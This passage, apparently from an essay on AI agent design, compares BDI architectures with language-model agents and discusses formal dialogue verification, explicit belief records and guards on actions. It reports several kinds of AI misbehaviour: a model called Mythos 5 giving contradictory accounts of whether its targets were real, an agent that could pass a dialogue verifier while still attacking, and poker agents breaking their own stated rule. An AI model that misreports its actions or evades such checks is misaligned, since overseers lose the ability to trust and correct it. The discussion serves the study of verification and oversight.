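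Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model handle the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks the results. Several systems already combine traditional agents and language models in related ways. Dignum and Dignum also argue that a wrong action can be worse than none. An agent that can't find a suitable plan can ask the user, but if it makes a wrong booking, other agents may act on that booking long before anyone notices the mistake.

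At AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, made a different proposal. They accept that a language model agent has no explicit beliefs or commitments for a verifier to use, and want to construct a record from its conversations. A verification agent would question the language model agent, or observe it talking to a person, and translate its assertions into logical rules. Let Σ_D be the rules from the dialogue, Σ_P the rules of the conversation and Σ_V the required properties. Verification succeeds if no contradiction follows from all three together:

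Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

If the agent asserts that *p* leads to *q* and later that *q* leads to *r*, but the required properties do not allow *r* to follow from *p*, verification fails. A failure may also mean that the properties are too strict.

This could expose inconsistencies without access to the model's internals. A verifier that compared Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated with its answer that they were real would find a contradiction. But the only moves in the formal dialogue are opening a topic, asserting something and closing. An agent that always gave the right answer and attacked anyway would pass, because the attack is not part of the dialogue. Nieves and colleagues also acknowledge that reliably translating a model's varied, context-dependent text into logic is an open problem.

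Opponents of a return to BDI structure can reply that hand-written plans never covered open-ended work. Robot r1 needed nine plans to clear garbage from 25 squares, and the aircraft agent that researchers checked against three rules of the air had 44 plans. People use language model agents because these agents can respond to requests that no programmer foresaw. Dignum and Dignum concede that traditional agents are limited because people have to add all their knowledge by hand. A similar limit applies to systems in which a language model translates a question into code or logic and a program then computes the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this approach makes the reasoning faithful by construction but doesn't extend to open-ended problems that can't be translated.

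They can also reply that an explicit record proves little if the model can ignore it. Wang's poker agents wrote down their beliefs and the rule for acting on them, much as an advocate of BDI structure might ask, and still broke the rule in 13.9% of decisions. Headings such as "beliefs" and "intentions" in a prompt would only add more text that the model can ignore. The headings could even do harm if a tidy record led people to trust an explanation that had little to do with the action.

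This second reply is convincing against BDI vocabulary in a prompt, but much less so against a BDI architecture, where ordinary code reads the record. If code had compared the poker agent's two numbers and chosen the move, the agent could never have broken its rule, and a verifier could have proved that it raises only when its estimated chance is high enough. The estimates would still have come from the model, and Wang found that almost a third of them were off by more than 0.15. As with the car, the guarantee would be that the action always agrees with the belief, whether or not the belief is true. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly recommend having a reliable validator intercept impossible actions instead of leaving the model to decide when to check.

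Coverage is a harder problem. Someone could write the poker rule as a guard because it compares two numbers. If an agent is asked to fix a program's failing tests, a developer can write guards for a few dangerous actions, such as deleting files outside the project. But nobody has a general rule for which line of code to change, so the reasons for most of the agent's edits would remain in text it can ignore.
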